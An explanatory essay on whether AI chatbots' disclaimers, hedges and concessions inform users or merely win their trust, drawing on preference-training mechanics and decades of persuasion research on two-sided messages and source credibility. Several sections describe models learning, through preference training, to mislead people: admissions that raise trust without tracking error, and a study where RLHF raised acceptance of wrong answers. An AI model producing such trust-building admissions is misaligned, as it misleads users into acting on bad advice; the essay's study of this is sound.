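# Admissions of limitation by AI models: disclosure or persuasion?

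## What is the difference between admitting a limit to inform and admitting it to persuade?

An admission of limitation is any statement by which a source lowers its own apparent authority. An AI model may say, for example, that it can make mistakes, that it is not an expert, or that its argument has another side. Such a remark can inform the reader of a real weakness in the answer, but it can also make the model seem honest without helping the reader judge the answer. Developers train models partly on people's preferences between answers. People may well prefer answers that seem honest, so training could favour admissions that make a model seem honest but don't inform the reader.

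Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe with a common blood-pressure tablet. The model answers and adds, "I'm not a doctor and could be wrong." It is right about questions like this 95% of the time. Someone else asks about a rarely prescribed drug and gets an equally fluent answer with the same disclaimer, but the model is right about such drugs only 30% of the time. The disclaimer is true in both cases, but it doesn't help either person tell how reliable their answer is. It would be a useful warning if the model added it only to the answer about the rare drug. If the disclaimer instead makes both people think the model is more candid, it does little harm to the first person but makes the second more likely to act on bad advice.

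Real models differ widely in how often they add this sentence. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) put 19 mental-health cases to 41 models and collected 35,055 answers. About 11% of the answers included a statement that the model was not a doctor or not qualified to give medical advice. Twenty-one of the models included one in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in 91%. The statement appeared in 14% of answers to patients and caregivers but only 6% of answers to clinicians, although the clinical facts were the same.

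That audit deliberately did not define right answers, so it cannot show whether the disclaimers accompanied the bad advice. For each of several chatbots, the older paper *Evaluating Large Language Models for Health-related Queries with Presuppositions* (2023) examined 100 answers that went along with a false health claim. A generic warning to consult medical professionals appeared in 25% of these answers from ChatGPT, 28% from GPT-4 and 32% from Bing Copilot.

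### Hedges, disclaimers and concessions

A hedge expresses doubt about a particular claim, as in "The rash might be a reaction to the new tablets." *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) defines hedging language as words or phrases that soften a statement, such as "somewhat" or "possibly". A disclaimer is a general statement about the source's limits, such as "I can make mistakes." A concession admits a weakness in one's own case, or grants a point to the other side, while still arguing for a conclusion, as in "Therapy alone works for many people, but I would still ask about medication."

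Concessions show most clearly how an admission can serve the person making it. *Show concessions* (Antaki and Wetherell, 1999) described a pattern in ordinary talk in which conceding a point strengthens the speaker's position, though conceding normally weakens it. *Show concession* (Antaki, 2023) illustrates the pattern with a speaker who claims that New Zealanders are not spoilt the way Americans are. The speaker grants that there are always a few extremes, then says "but" and repeats that the average New Zealander is unspoilt. By raising this trivial exception first, the speaker disposes of an objection that a listener might have pressed much harder.

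People also hedge for social reasons. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews the linguistic research and finds that they do it to be polite, especially towards someone of higher status, and to protect their credibility in case they are wrong. Language models learn the phrase "I might be mistaken" from human writing, where it has never been purely a report of probability.

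### Does the admission track error, and does it raise trust?

These two questions are independent, and much confusion comes from answering one with evidence about the other.

Tracking is the degree to which admissions are more frequent or stronger when the model is more likely to be wrong. It can be present but weak. In the tests in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so a hedge was some evidence of error. But a reader who assumed that answers without a hedge were right would have been mistaken about 40% of the time.

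A developer's own rules can require a model's admissions of uncertainty to track how likely it is to be wrong. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, calls for them to express uncertainty whenever this would or should influence what the user does. It also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, a confident wrong answer. Under that ranking, hedging makes a right answer worse and a wrong answer better, so it is worthwhile only when error is likely enough. The Model Spec also says that trust is earned partly by being forthright about limitations. That is a legitimate way to earn trust, but it becomes a problem if an admission gains the user's trust without informing them.

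Only an experiment on readers can show whether an admission raises their trust. Sometimes it lowers trust just where it should. In one condition of *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), the experimenters added hedges only to the AI's turns that they knew were wrong. People's acceptance of the wrong turns fell from 59% to 34%. Their acceptance of the right ones fell from 79% to 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

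Crossing the two questions gives four combinations.

| | Raises trust | Does not raise trust |
|---|---|---|
| **Tracks error** | A model admits doubt only about the drug interactions it often gets wrong. Users notice, and trust its plain answers more. | Hedges sit only on wrong turns, as in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, and people accept fewer of those turns. |
| **Does not track error** | "I'm not a doctor and could be wrong" follows good and bad answers alike, and users take it for honesty. | A disclaimer follows nearly every answer, as with Qwen 3.5 Plus, and users skip over it. |

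The reader's reaction in the bottom-right entry is an assumption, because Flathers and colleagues studied only answers. The top-left case is harmless, and is what a good adviser does. Its rise in trust differs from the worrying one just below it in its cause. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls trust warranted if it results from the system's trustworthiness, meaning that a change in the system's actual ability would change the trust. It gives a polished interface as an example of a cause of unwarranted trust. A polished interface may come with a good model, since a large budget can buy both, but a user won over by the interface would trust the system just as much if the model got worse. The same is true of a user won over by a uniform disclaimer. But if a model whose hedges track its reliability got worse, it would hedge more, and users would have a reason to trust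 it less.

### Trust, reliance, credibility and persuasiveness

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the system produces. In their account, beliefs shape attitudes and attitudes shape intentions, but people act on their intentions only as circumstances permit. An operator may trust an automated system but lack the time to switch it on. Conversely, a tired programmer may accept code suggestions without much faith in them. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among the things that lead people to rely on AI.

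A questionnaire on trust therefore cannot replace a record of what people did. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, ran a preregistered experiment with 500 people on using chatbots for health information. One group saw only a generic disclaimer, while the others first read cards describing particular risks. The cards lowered trust by a little under half a standard deviation but did not make readers more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. The experiment did not test whether they then relied on the right answers. As *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, logs of real conversations record what users type next but miss most private beliefs and later decisions.

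Credibility also differs from persuasiveness. Credibility is how trustworthy or expert a source seems, while persuasiveness is how far its message changes attitudes or choices. A salesman who mentions a scratch on the door may seem unusually honest and still lose the sale because the buyer now knows about it. A message can also persuade without improving anyone's opinion of its source. The scoring guide in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) credits hedging with reducing the other person's urge to argue, an effect that depends on how open the speaker sounds, not how accurate the claim is.

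According to the research that Ulmer and colleagues review, confident speakers seem persuasive at first but lose credibility once listeners find out they were wrong, whereas speakers who hedged keep more of their listeners' trust. But the listener has to discover the error, and someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar drug often won't.

### How preference training works

Preference training starts from a model that can already produce reasonable answers. Raters, who may be people or other AI models, see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers, so that the chosen answers tend to score higher than the rejected ones. They then adjust the original model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty that keeps it from drifting too far from where it began. *Human Alignment of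 Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) credits this approach to work by Christiano and colleagues in 2017. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that some newer methods skip the reward model and adjust the original model directly on the pairs.

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the chance that a rater prefers A is

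P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The formula has no term for truth, so accuracy affects the result only to the extent that raters notice it and base their choice on it.

This procedure can make a phrase more common. At the theoretical optimum, the trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(r/τ), where r is the reward model's score and τ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. Suppose an answer exists in two versions, identical except that one ends with "I could be wrong", and the original model adds the phrase 10% of the time. If the reward model scores the version with the phrase 0.2 higher and τ is 0.1, the odds of the phrase rise by a factor of e², about 7.4, and its share goes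 from 10% to roughly 45%. If the phrase instead lowers the score by 0.2, its share falls to about 1.5%. If the phrase raises the score equally for right and wrong answers, it becomes more common in both.

"Persuasion" here means an effect on readers that training may select for, even if neither the model nor its developers want to persuade anyone. This calculation requires only that raters slightly prefer answers with the phrase, perhaps without being able to say why.

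OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that spread in this unplanned way, in which its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Investigators traced much of this to a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward scored answers containing the creature words above answers to the same problem without them. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. The habit also grew in answers given without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI describes a loop in which rewarded answers contain the tic, the model produces it more often, and some of the model's own answers then become training material. Goblins are easy to spot, but an investigator might never think to count "I could be wrong" because it reads like good manners.

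There is also direct evidence that preference training can make wrong answers more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied the standard form of this training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), by having people judge under a time limit whether a model's output was correct. The training did not make the model better at the tasks, but the rate at which people accepted wrong output as correct rose by 24.1% on reading questions and 18.3% on programming problems. The paper calls this effect unintended sophistry. The figures are for whole answers, so they don't show how much admissions of limitation contributed.

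### The hypothesis and what would count against it

The hypothesis under test is that preference training makes models produce admissions of limitation that raise users' trust without tracking error.

The hypothesis fails if training discourages admissions, and there are signs of this. Ulmer and colleagues cite findings that reward models penalise hedges. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, argues on philosophical grounds that raters punish doubt, so training produces unearned confidence instead of false modesty. Medical disclaimers have also become rarer. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found them in 26.3% of language models' answers to medical questions in 2022 and in 0.97% by 2025. This is evidence against a broad version of the hypothesis, in which every kind of admission spreads. It is weaker evidence against a narrow version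 about graceful concessions in the middle of confident arguments, because successive commercial models differ in much besides preference training, and a penalty on "I'm not sure" doesn't show how training affects such concessions.

The hypothesis also fails if admissions don't raise trust. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) treats it as well established that a hedged tone lowers perceived trust and a confident tone inflates it, even for wrong answers. If that also holds for disclaimers and concessions, a model that admits limits indiscriminately has a different fault, since it lowers people's trust in its good answers as well as its bad ones.

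Alternatively, the admissions might raise trust and deserve to, because they appear mostly in the answers most likely to be wrong. The best test would compare one model's answers to the same questions before and after preference training, and show both sets to users. If the admissions became rarer after training, or matched actual errors more closely, or if users trusted the answers no more with the admissions than without them, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis.

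## Do messages that admit the other side persuade better?

Psychologists studied admissions of weakness in human persuasion long before chatbots existed. Most of their experiments compare a one-sided message, which gives only the arguments for its conclusion, with a two-sided version of the same message, which also mentions points against it. On average the two versions persuade about equally well, but two-sided messages tend to do a little better than one-sided ones when they answer the opposing points and a little worse when they merely mention them.

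### The wartime experiment

Early in 1945, the US Army feared that its soldiers were too optimistic about the war ending soon, and it wanted to convince them that much fighting remained. The people who made Army programmes often argued about whether to mention the other side. Some thought this would only raise doubts. Others thought it was fairer, and expected that men who already disagreed would spend a one-sided programme rehearsing their own arguments. *The Effect of Presenting "One Side" versus "Both Sides" in Changing Opinions* (Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield, 1949) tested the two approaches on soldiers in training.

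They used two radio recordings in which a commentator argued that the war against Japan would last at least two years after victory in Europe. The one-sided recording ran for about 15 minutes and covered topics such as the distances in the Pacific and the size of the Japanese army that American troops had not yet met. The two-sided recording reached the same conclusion and contained all of the same material, plus four minutes on American advantages such as naval superiority and Japan's shipping losses.

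Soldiers from eight companies first filled in what they thought was a general War Department survey. The following week, one platoon from each company heard the one-sided recording during its normal orientation hour, another heard the two-sided recording, and a third, the control group, heard neither. The men then answered some of the same questions again, on a form that seemed to be only about their opinion of the programme. The forms were anonymous, so the researchers matched each man's two forms by details such as his date of birth. They matched 214 men in each listening group and 197 in the control group.

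The main question was how long the war against Japan would last. For each recording, the researchers took the percentage of men who lengthened their estimate by at least half a year and subtracted the percentage who shortened it. They then subtracted the control group's net figure, because war news could also have changed men's minds. Across all the men, the two recordings did almost equally well. Among men who had expected a war of less than two years, the net shift was 48% for the two-sided recording and 36% for the one-sided one. Among those who already expected a longer war, it was 23% for the two-sided recording and 52% for the one-sided one. The two-sided recording also did better among high-school graduates (49% to 35%) and worse among the other men (31% to 46%).

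In June 1949, the Social Science Research Council, which sponsored the book containing this study, concluded that the best choice depended on the audience's initial opinions and intellectual ability. But the case for choosing a one-sided message rests on one small group. When Hovland and his co-workers divided the men by both schooling and initial opinion, the two-sided recording did better in three of the four groups. The exception was men who had not finished high school and already expected a long war. Among them, the one-sided recording produced a net shift of 64%, and the two-sided one a shift of −3%. About a quarter of all the men expected a long war and about half had not finished high school, so this group probably had only around fifty members across both recordings. The researchers calculated that chance would produce so large a difference less than once in a hundred times, but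 they also warned that results for the small groups were very unstable.

They had also expected the two-sided recording to seem more complete, but it did not. A net 54% of its listeners said it did a good job of giving the facts, compared with 61% for the one-sided recording. The likely reason was that neither recording mentioned possible Russian help against Japan, which was in the news because Moscow had just announced that it would not renew its non-aggression pact with Tokyo. In answer to an open question, 23% of the men who heard the two-sided recording pointed out this omission, compared with 13% of those who heard the other.

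The omission hurt the recording's credibility most among men who knew what was missing. Of the optimists who counted on a great deal of Russian help, only 37% said the two-sided recording presented the facts well, while 53% said so of the one-sided recording. Among the other optimists, the figures were 61% and 56%. A message that appears to cover both sides can therefore lose credibility by leaving out an important objection, but mainly among people who already know the objection, and a chatbot's users often don't.

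A later experiment suggested that two-sided messages help people keep a new opinion when they later encounter opposing arguments, an advantage that a questionnaire filled in straight after the message would miss. Cohen (1964), in *The Communication*, describes how Lumsdaine and Janis gave people a one-sided or a two-sided message arguing that Russia would be unable to make atomic bombs for many years. A week later, half of each group were given the opposing case. Of these, the people who had heard the two-sided message held on to their new opinion better. Among the rest, the two versions worked equally well.

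### Answering an objection or merely mentioning it

A two-sided message is refutational if it answers the opposing points and nonrefutational if it only mentions them. A leaflet recommending a vaccine might mention only that the vaccine often causes a sore arm, which would be nonrefutational, or it might add that the illness is much worse, which would be refutational. The wartime recording is hard to classify because it argued that the war would be long despite America's advantages but did not dispute that those advantages were real.

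Allen (1991), in *Meta-analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one-sided and two-sided messages*, combined the results of many experiments. On average, two-sided messages persuaded people better than one-sided messages when they answered the objections, and worse when they did not. Allen also tested the idea that the better choice depends on whether the audience already agrees, but the results did not support it.

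An earlier meta-analysis by Jackson and Allen (1987) had produced the same ranking, and *Testing a model of message sidedness* tested it directly by comparing all three types using 17 different messages. The ranking held, and the effects were consistent across the messages. Using many messages matters because an experiment with only one, such as the Army study, can't separate the effect of admitting an objection from the effect of that particular objection.

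O'Keefe (1999) then carried out a larger meta-analysis of 107 studies with 20,111 participants. He separated consumer advertisements from messages on other topics, such as health or public policy, and examined credibility separately from persuasiveness. In a parallel review, *Argumentation Explicitness and Persuasive Effect* (1998), credibility covers ratings of competence, trustworthiness and believability, and persuasiveness covers changes of opinion, agreement after the message, and stated intentions.

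The table shows how each type of two-sided message compared with a one-sided message.

| Type of two-sided message | Credibility | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Not advertising, refutational | Higher | Higher |
| Not advertising, nonrefutational | No significant difference | Lower |
| Advertising, refutational | No significant difference (few studies) | No significant difference (few studies) |
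| Advertising, nonrefutational | Higher | No significant difference |

O'Keefe also found that the audience's initial position and education did not substantially influence these effects. The best-known lesson of the wartime experiment, that a speaker should decide whether to present one side or both based on the audience, therefore did not hold as a general rule.

### How large and how dependable are the effects?

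Meta-analyses in this field usually express an effect as a correlation, r, between which version of a message people saw and how far it persuaded them. It runs from −1 to 1. Here a positive value means the two-sided version did better, and zero means no difference. For example, if equal numbers of people see each version and half of all readers are persuaded, an r of 0.08 means the two-sided message persuades 54% of its readers and the one-sided message 46%.

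*Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) summarises O'Keefe's results. Refutational messages were more persuasive than one-sided ones, with an average r of 0.08 across 42 studies, while nonrefutational messages were less persuasive than one-sided ones, with an average r of −0.05 across 65 studies. In an imaginary audience, an r of −0.05 means that the nonrefutational message persuades 47.5% and the one-sided message 52.5%.

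When the two types are combined, the gains and losses cancel. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reanalysed research on 30 choices a persuader might face, such as whether to tell a story or use humour. To compare two-sided with one-sided messages, it used the same 107 studies and found an average r of −0.002, the closest to zero of all 30. The median for the 30 choices was about 0.10, which O'Keefe and Hoeken compare to a difference of three points on an IQ scale.

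An r near zero means that two-sided messages persuade about as well as one-sided messages. The two Army recordings were about equally persuasive when the researchers counted all the men together.

The choice may still matter in some cases, even though the average effect is near zero. The 95% confidence interval, which describes uncertainty about the average itself, runs from −0.035 to 0.030. The 95% prediction interval, which describes where the effect is likely to fall in the next comparable study, runs from −0.277 to 0.273. At the top of that range, in the imaginary audience above, the two-sided message would persuade about 64% and the one-sided message 36%. At the bottom, the figures would be reversed.

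The prediction interval is wider because the true effect varies from one study to the next. In simplified form, the two intervals are

confidence interval = average ± 1.98 × SE

prediction interval = average ± 1.98 × √(SE² + τ²)

where SE is the standard error of the average and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across studies. More studies reduce SE, so the confidence interval narrows around the average. They do not reduce τ. Working back from the published intervals gives an SE of about 0.016 and a τ of about 0.14. If the true effects follow a bell curve, nearly a quarter of future studies would have an effect above 0.10 and about another quarter an effect below −0.10.

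A rough calculation from the two averages suggests that about a fifth of this variation comes from whether a message answers an objection or merely mentions it. O'Keefe and Hoeken tested whether other conditions, such as features of the message or the audience, made the effects of the 30 choices more predictable, and found that they helped little even when two were combined. The consistent results in *Testing a model of message sidedness* don't contradict this, because one team's experiment on 17 messages varies in fewer ways than 107 studies by many teams.

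Detecting effects this small also requires large experiments. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculate that a study needs 780 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an r of 0.10, but the median study in their collection had 161. By the same reasoning, detecting an r of 0.05 would take about 3,100. So a single small study is weak evidence about admissions in general, whether it finds a large benefit from admitting a weakness or none.

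### More credible but no more persuasive

The advertising result matters most for chatbots. An advertisement that merely mentions a weakness in the product seems more credible than one that doesn't, but on average it is not detectably more persuasive. The average effect on persuasion could still be a small gain or a small loss.

Eisend's *Two-sided advertising: A meta-analysis* (2006) covered only advertising. According to *The impact of refutation on credibility*, Eisend also found two-sided messages more credible than one-sided ones. He noted that this advantage depends on consumers thinking the advertiser made the admission voluntarily. An advertiser who mentions a drawback because the law requires it, as with the health warning in a cigarette advertisement, seems less credible than one who does so by choice. O'Keefe and Hoeken excluded Eisend's meta-analysis from their own because it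 included several effects from the same participants or the same pair of messages. Such effects are not independent, so counting them separately can make an average look more certain than it is.

People are usually more willing to believe a source they trust, so we might expect greater credibility to make a message more persuasive. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) showed this effect by giving Yale students the same articles, attributed to either a trusted or a distrusted source. An article on atomic submarines, for example, was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper Pravda. The net share of opinions that moved towards the article was 23.0% with the trusted sources and 6.6% with the distrusted ones. Four weeks later, the trusted sources' advantage had disappeared.

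Unlike a trusted name, an admission of weakness also gives the reader a reason to reject the message, as when a salesman points out a scratch on the door. This may roughly cancel out the gain in credibility, which would explain the advertising result. Alternatively, the gain may be too small to change many decisions. Mentioning a scratch probably does much less for a salesman's credibility than Oppenheimer's name did for an article on submarines. We can't tell from O'Keefe's averages which explanation is right.

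*The impact of refutation on credibility* also shows more directly the gap between finding a message credible and acting on it. Each of 853 Belgian teenagers read a message against binge drinking or marijuana. Every message admitted something in favour of the behaviour, and half then answered the point. When the message used rational arguments about binge drinking, answering the point raised the source's credibility from 4.83 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. When it used emotional arguments on the same subject, answering the point made no significant difference. No group read a one-sided message, so the experiment can't show whether the admission itself made the source more credible.

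Teenagers who found a message more credible also tended to have a better opinion of it, with a correlation of 0.52, but the correlation between credibility and their intention to binge drink or use marijuana was only −0.07. Credibility accounted for about 27% of the variation in their opinions of the message and about half a percent of the variation in their intentions. Some of the stronger correlation may only reflect people answering similar questions in similar ways. Even so, a researcher who asked these teenagers to rate the messages would have learned very little about which message would change their behaviour.

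### What this implies for chatbots

In preference training, raters give something close to an opinion of the message, and they usually don't have to act on the answers they choose. An advertiser who learned that admitting a weakness made people trust the advertisement but didn't increase sales would have little reason to continue. A reward model is trained on raters' choices, which include no equivalent of sales, so if raters prefer answers that seem honest, training can make admissions more common even when they don't change anyone's decisions. Experiments on advertising cannot show whether raters do prefer such answers.

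An admission that makes a chatbot seem credible without making that particular answer more persuasive can still be risky, because it may make later answers more persuasive. The Yale experiment suggests that people are more easily persuaded by a source they already trust, and someone may ask the same chatbot dozens of questions. After a model admits a trivial drawback of one laptop, for example, the user might follow its advice about a pension more readily. The studies in O'Keefe's meta-analysis compared the effects of individual messages, so they offer no direct evidence of an effect on later answers.

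Most chatbot answers are also not advertisements. Consumers know an advertiser wants to sell something, so mentioning a weakness goes against the advertiser's obvious interest. A person who asks about blood pressure may not think the chatbot has any interest in the answer. Outside advertising, O'Keefe found that messages that mentioned an objection without answering it were less persuasive than messages that left it out, and not significantly more credible. If the same holds for chatbots, a model that lists objections to its advice without answering them would be slightly less persuasive and seem no more honest.

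The evidence gives more reason to watch for concessions that the model then answers, such as "Some doctors prefer to wait, but the evidence favours treating this now." Outside advertising, messages of this kind gained both credibility and persuasiveness. They can also be good answers, since a doctor who knows the main objection and has a sound reply ought to persuade more people than one who ignores it. But if the model uses the same pattern when its reply is wrong, a reader who doesn't know the subject will find it hard to tell.

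The comparison is weakest for the most common kinds of admission. "I'm not a doctor and could be wrong" lowers the authority of the source but gives no argument against the conclusion, so it is not a two-sided message and fits none of O'Keefe's four categories. Users may also assume that a company's lawyers insisted on such a sentence. If so, Eisend's finding about required disclosures suggests that it would do little to make the source seem honest. Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues combined 61 papers on disclosures that a company has paid for a message, and found that these disclosures even lowered the message's credibility, along with people's attitudes towards the brand. Only experiments with AI systems can show how users react to a chatbot's disclaimer.

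A rater who sees a one-sided answer next to a two-sided one can also notice at once what the first leaves out, which a reader who sees only a one-sided message may never do. This could make raters' preference for the two-sided answer stronger than the published averages suggest.

Those averages may also be a poor guide to what preference training would produce. An average r near zero describes the two-sided messages that researchers wrote. Training raises the probability of whichever versions score best, so it could favour the unusually effective ones near the top of the prediction interval. Much of the variation between studies may come from their topics and audiences, which training does not control. But to the extent that it comes from wording, training that compares many thousands of answers could find phrasings that persuade much better than the average concession.

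## Which admissions of weakness raise trust, and why?

An average effect near zero can hide some admissions that work well and others that backfire. Experiments on particular kinds of admission suggest that people trust a source more when it mentions a small flaw it could have left out. They mostly see the source as more honest, while its perceived expertise tends to stay the same or fall. A source that expresses doubt about its main claim tends to persuade people less than one that sounds sure.

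### Why a flaw can make a seller seem honest

The usual explanation comes from attribution theory, the branch of social psychology that studies how people explain behaviour. When a car dealer says that an engine is excellent, the reason could be that the engine is excellent or that the dealer wants to sell the car. When the dealer says that the heater is slow, the wish to sell doesn't explain the remark. The buyer concludes that the heater is slow and that this dealer tells the truth even when it might lose the sale. The buyer may then believe more of what the dealer said about the engine.

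Settle and Golden (1974), in *Attribution Theory and Advertiser Credibility*, tested this idea with advertisements for five products. They compared versions that claimed the product was superior in every respect with versions that disclaimed superiority in some respects. The disclaimers raised people's confidence in the advertising claims, but people expected the product to be about equally valuable either way. These results are compatible because greater confidence in each claim can make up for having fewer claims. For example, someone who gives each of five claims a 60% chance of being true expects three good features, as does someone who gives each of four claims a 75% chance.

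Roering and Paul, in *The effect of the consistency of product claims*, also found that disclaiming superiority on some attributes could make the other claims more believable. In their study, the mixed advertisements raised the product's expected value too. Outside advertising, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's dissertation on conflicts of interest, cites research in which company managers who gave bad news about future earnings seemed more credible, at least in the short term.

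The buyer infers that a dealer who is honest about the heater is also honest about the engine, but this inference can fail in several ways. The dealer may have lost nothing by admitting the fault, because the buyer would have noticed it on a test drive. The dealer may also have learned that customers like candour, in which case the wish to sell explains the admission after all. Golden made a related point in a reply to a published comment on the 1974 study, arguing that people in advertising experiments are not naive and that their past experience of advertisements affects how they explain a new one.

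Even when a car dealer sincerely admits that the heater is faulty, the buyer learns little about the engine if the dealer has much more to lose by being honest about it. An entirely honest dealer may also not know that the engine is failing. This lack of knowledge matters most for language models, because a model can add "I could be wrong" to an answer without being able to detect its own mistakes.

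### Who reveals the flaw

Trial lawyers sometimes disclose damaging facts about their own client before the other side can, a tactic known as stealing thunder. *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle, 1993) tested it in two simulated trials. In the first, 257 college students read or heard one of three versions of an assault case. In one version the damaging evidence about the defendant never came up, in another the prosecutor introduced it, and in the third the defence lawyer mentioned it before the prosecutor did. The evidence did the defendant less harm when the defence raised it first.

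A lawyer who steals thunder might also play down the evidence, and that could be what influences jurors. Dolnik, Case and Williams, in *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited*, found that the tactic influenced mock jurors even when the lawyer did not play down the evidence. It stopped working when the opposing lawyer told the jurors that it had been used on them. The attribution account predicts this, since the jurors could then explain the lawyer's candour as self-interest. Results in this field have been inconsistent, and Kotowski's master's thesis, *Persuasion through the Revelation of Self-Incriminating Information*, is about those inconsistencies.

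Stealing thunder works better than having someone else reveal the same fact, but that gives a lawyer little reason to volunteer something that would otherwise never come out. A chatbot is like a lawyer whose secret will come out when the user is likely to discover its mistake anyway, for example because the code it wrote won't run. When the user would never discover the mistake, the chatbot's choice is between admitting it and staying silent, and we can learn much less from mock trials about whether admitting it would raise trust.

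### A small flaw after the good points

An admission can also make something more attractive without making anyone seem more honest. *When Blemishing Leads to Blossoming* (Ein-Gar, Shiv and Tormala, 2012) reports four studies of the "blemishing effect", in which a minor drawback makes a product more appealing to people who have already begun to like it.

In their first study, 141 people read an online description of hiking boots. It began with an orthopaedic sole and then said either that the boots came in many colours or, as a drawback, that they came in only two. The researchers distracted half of the readers by asking them to count how often they looked away from the screen. Distracted readers were more interested in buying the boots with the drawback (4.26 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.29 without it). The other readers were more interested in the boots without the drawback (4.24,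 compared with 3.36 with it).

In the second study, which used real purchases, an experimenter offered cheap chocolate bars to 235 students just before an exam or while they were walking around campus. For some students, the bar was visibly a bit broken, and the experimenter said so. Students about to sit an exam bought an average of 0.41 bars when the chocolate was broken and 0.21 when it was intact. Students with no exam bought 0.25 when it was broken and 0.43 when it was intact. In a third study, 83 people answered questions about champagne glasses that didn't come in a hard box. When the description mentioned this drawback, people who tended to think about the whole picture were more willing to try the glasses, while people who tended to analyse details were less willing.

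In the fourth study, the order of the good and bad information affected only distracted participants. All 136 participants saw a picture of boots beside a slightly damaged shoebox, either before or after reading about seven good features. On a scale from −3 to 3, distracted participants rated the boots at 2.17 when the damaged box came last and 1.45 when it came first.

Distracted participants who saw the box last also rated the good features more highly and thought the box was less damaged. Ein-Gar and colleagues suggest that a small conflicting detail prompts people to reconsider their first impression, and that people who are not thinking hard then strengthen it instead of revising it. They ran an extra study with 75 distracted people to check whether the seller seemed more honest, and found no difference in perceived honesty, trustworthiness or credibility. With about 25 people in each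 of three groups, though, that study could reliably detect only a large difference.

The main results are also less secure than their consistency suggests. In the first three studies, all six comparisons between a product with a drawback and the same product without it have two-sided p-values between about 0.025 and 0.056, calculated from the published test statistics. Genuine effects would normally produce a wider spread, including some much smaller values. The evidence that a drawback affects distracted and attentive people differently is stronger, with p-values of about 0.004 or lower in each of these studies. It is therefore safer to conclude that attention matters than that a drawback reliably helps distracted people by any particular amount.

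### More honest but not more expert

A source of advice, unlike a product, needs to seem competent. Researchers who study trust in scientists often separate expertise from integrity (following the rules of the profession) and benevolence (wanting to do good). An admission of weakness can affect each one differently.

*Disclose Your Flaws!* (Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme, 2016) studied how readers judge a scientist who admits an error on a blog. The admission made the blogger seem to have more integrity and benevolence but less expertise, according to a summary in *No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021). The error was in the blog post, which overgeneralised some research, and not in the research itself. Notes on a talk, *Rainer Bromme on trust in science*, add that the blog experiments also varied whether the blogger or another expert raised the criticism.

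Altenmüller and colleagues then asked what happens when scientists doubt their own findings. They wrote an interview in which a fictional psychologist, Dr Romberg, looked back on one of his studies. In one version he said its results were probably not quite right because it had weaknesses, and in the other he said he didn't doubt them because it had none. They also varied whether he said he would adopt none, some or many of the reforms under discussion in psychology, such as publishing data openly.

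The researchers analysed responses from 337 of the 521 people who completed the study, excluding the other 184 mostly for failing comprehension checks. The admission raised ratings of Romberg's integrity and benevolence by 0.2 to 0.4 points on a six-point scale, depending on what he said about reforms. It had no significant effect on his perceived expertise or on how credible people expected his future findings to be. His plans for reform mattered much more, and they also tell readers more about his next study. Agreeing to adopt some reforms, rather than refusing them all, raised ratings of both his integrity and the credibility of his future findings by more than a point.

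This experiment compares an admission with a denial, because the other Romberg claimed there were no weaknesses rather than staying silent about them. In a second experiment, self-criticism had benefits largely because participants gave poor ratings to the Romberg who expressed no doubts. So people may have been punishing overconfidence more than rewarding candour.

*The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists* (Koetke, Schumann and colleagues, 2024) reports five preregistered studies with 2,034 people in total. People who thought scientists were humbler also trusted them more, and describing a particular scientist as high rather than low in humility raised trust. This is much better evidence than most in this field, but being told that a scientist is humble is different from hearing the scientist admit a limit. A comparison with an arrogant scientist also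 can't show whether people would trust a humble scientist more than one whose humility nobody mentioned.

### When experts express doubt

Expressing doubt can reduce trust because people treat confidence as a sign of knowledge, a tendency called the confidence heuristic. In *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, Price and Stone (2004) gave people the forecasts of two imaginary financial advisers. One gave moderate probabilities that matched how often the forecasts came true, while the other gave more extreme probabilities than the results justified. People tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and to think this adviser knew more. Researchers writing in Scientific American found that many people also assume a true expert "knows all". Under that assumption, an expert who admitted not knowing something would seem less expert.

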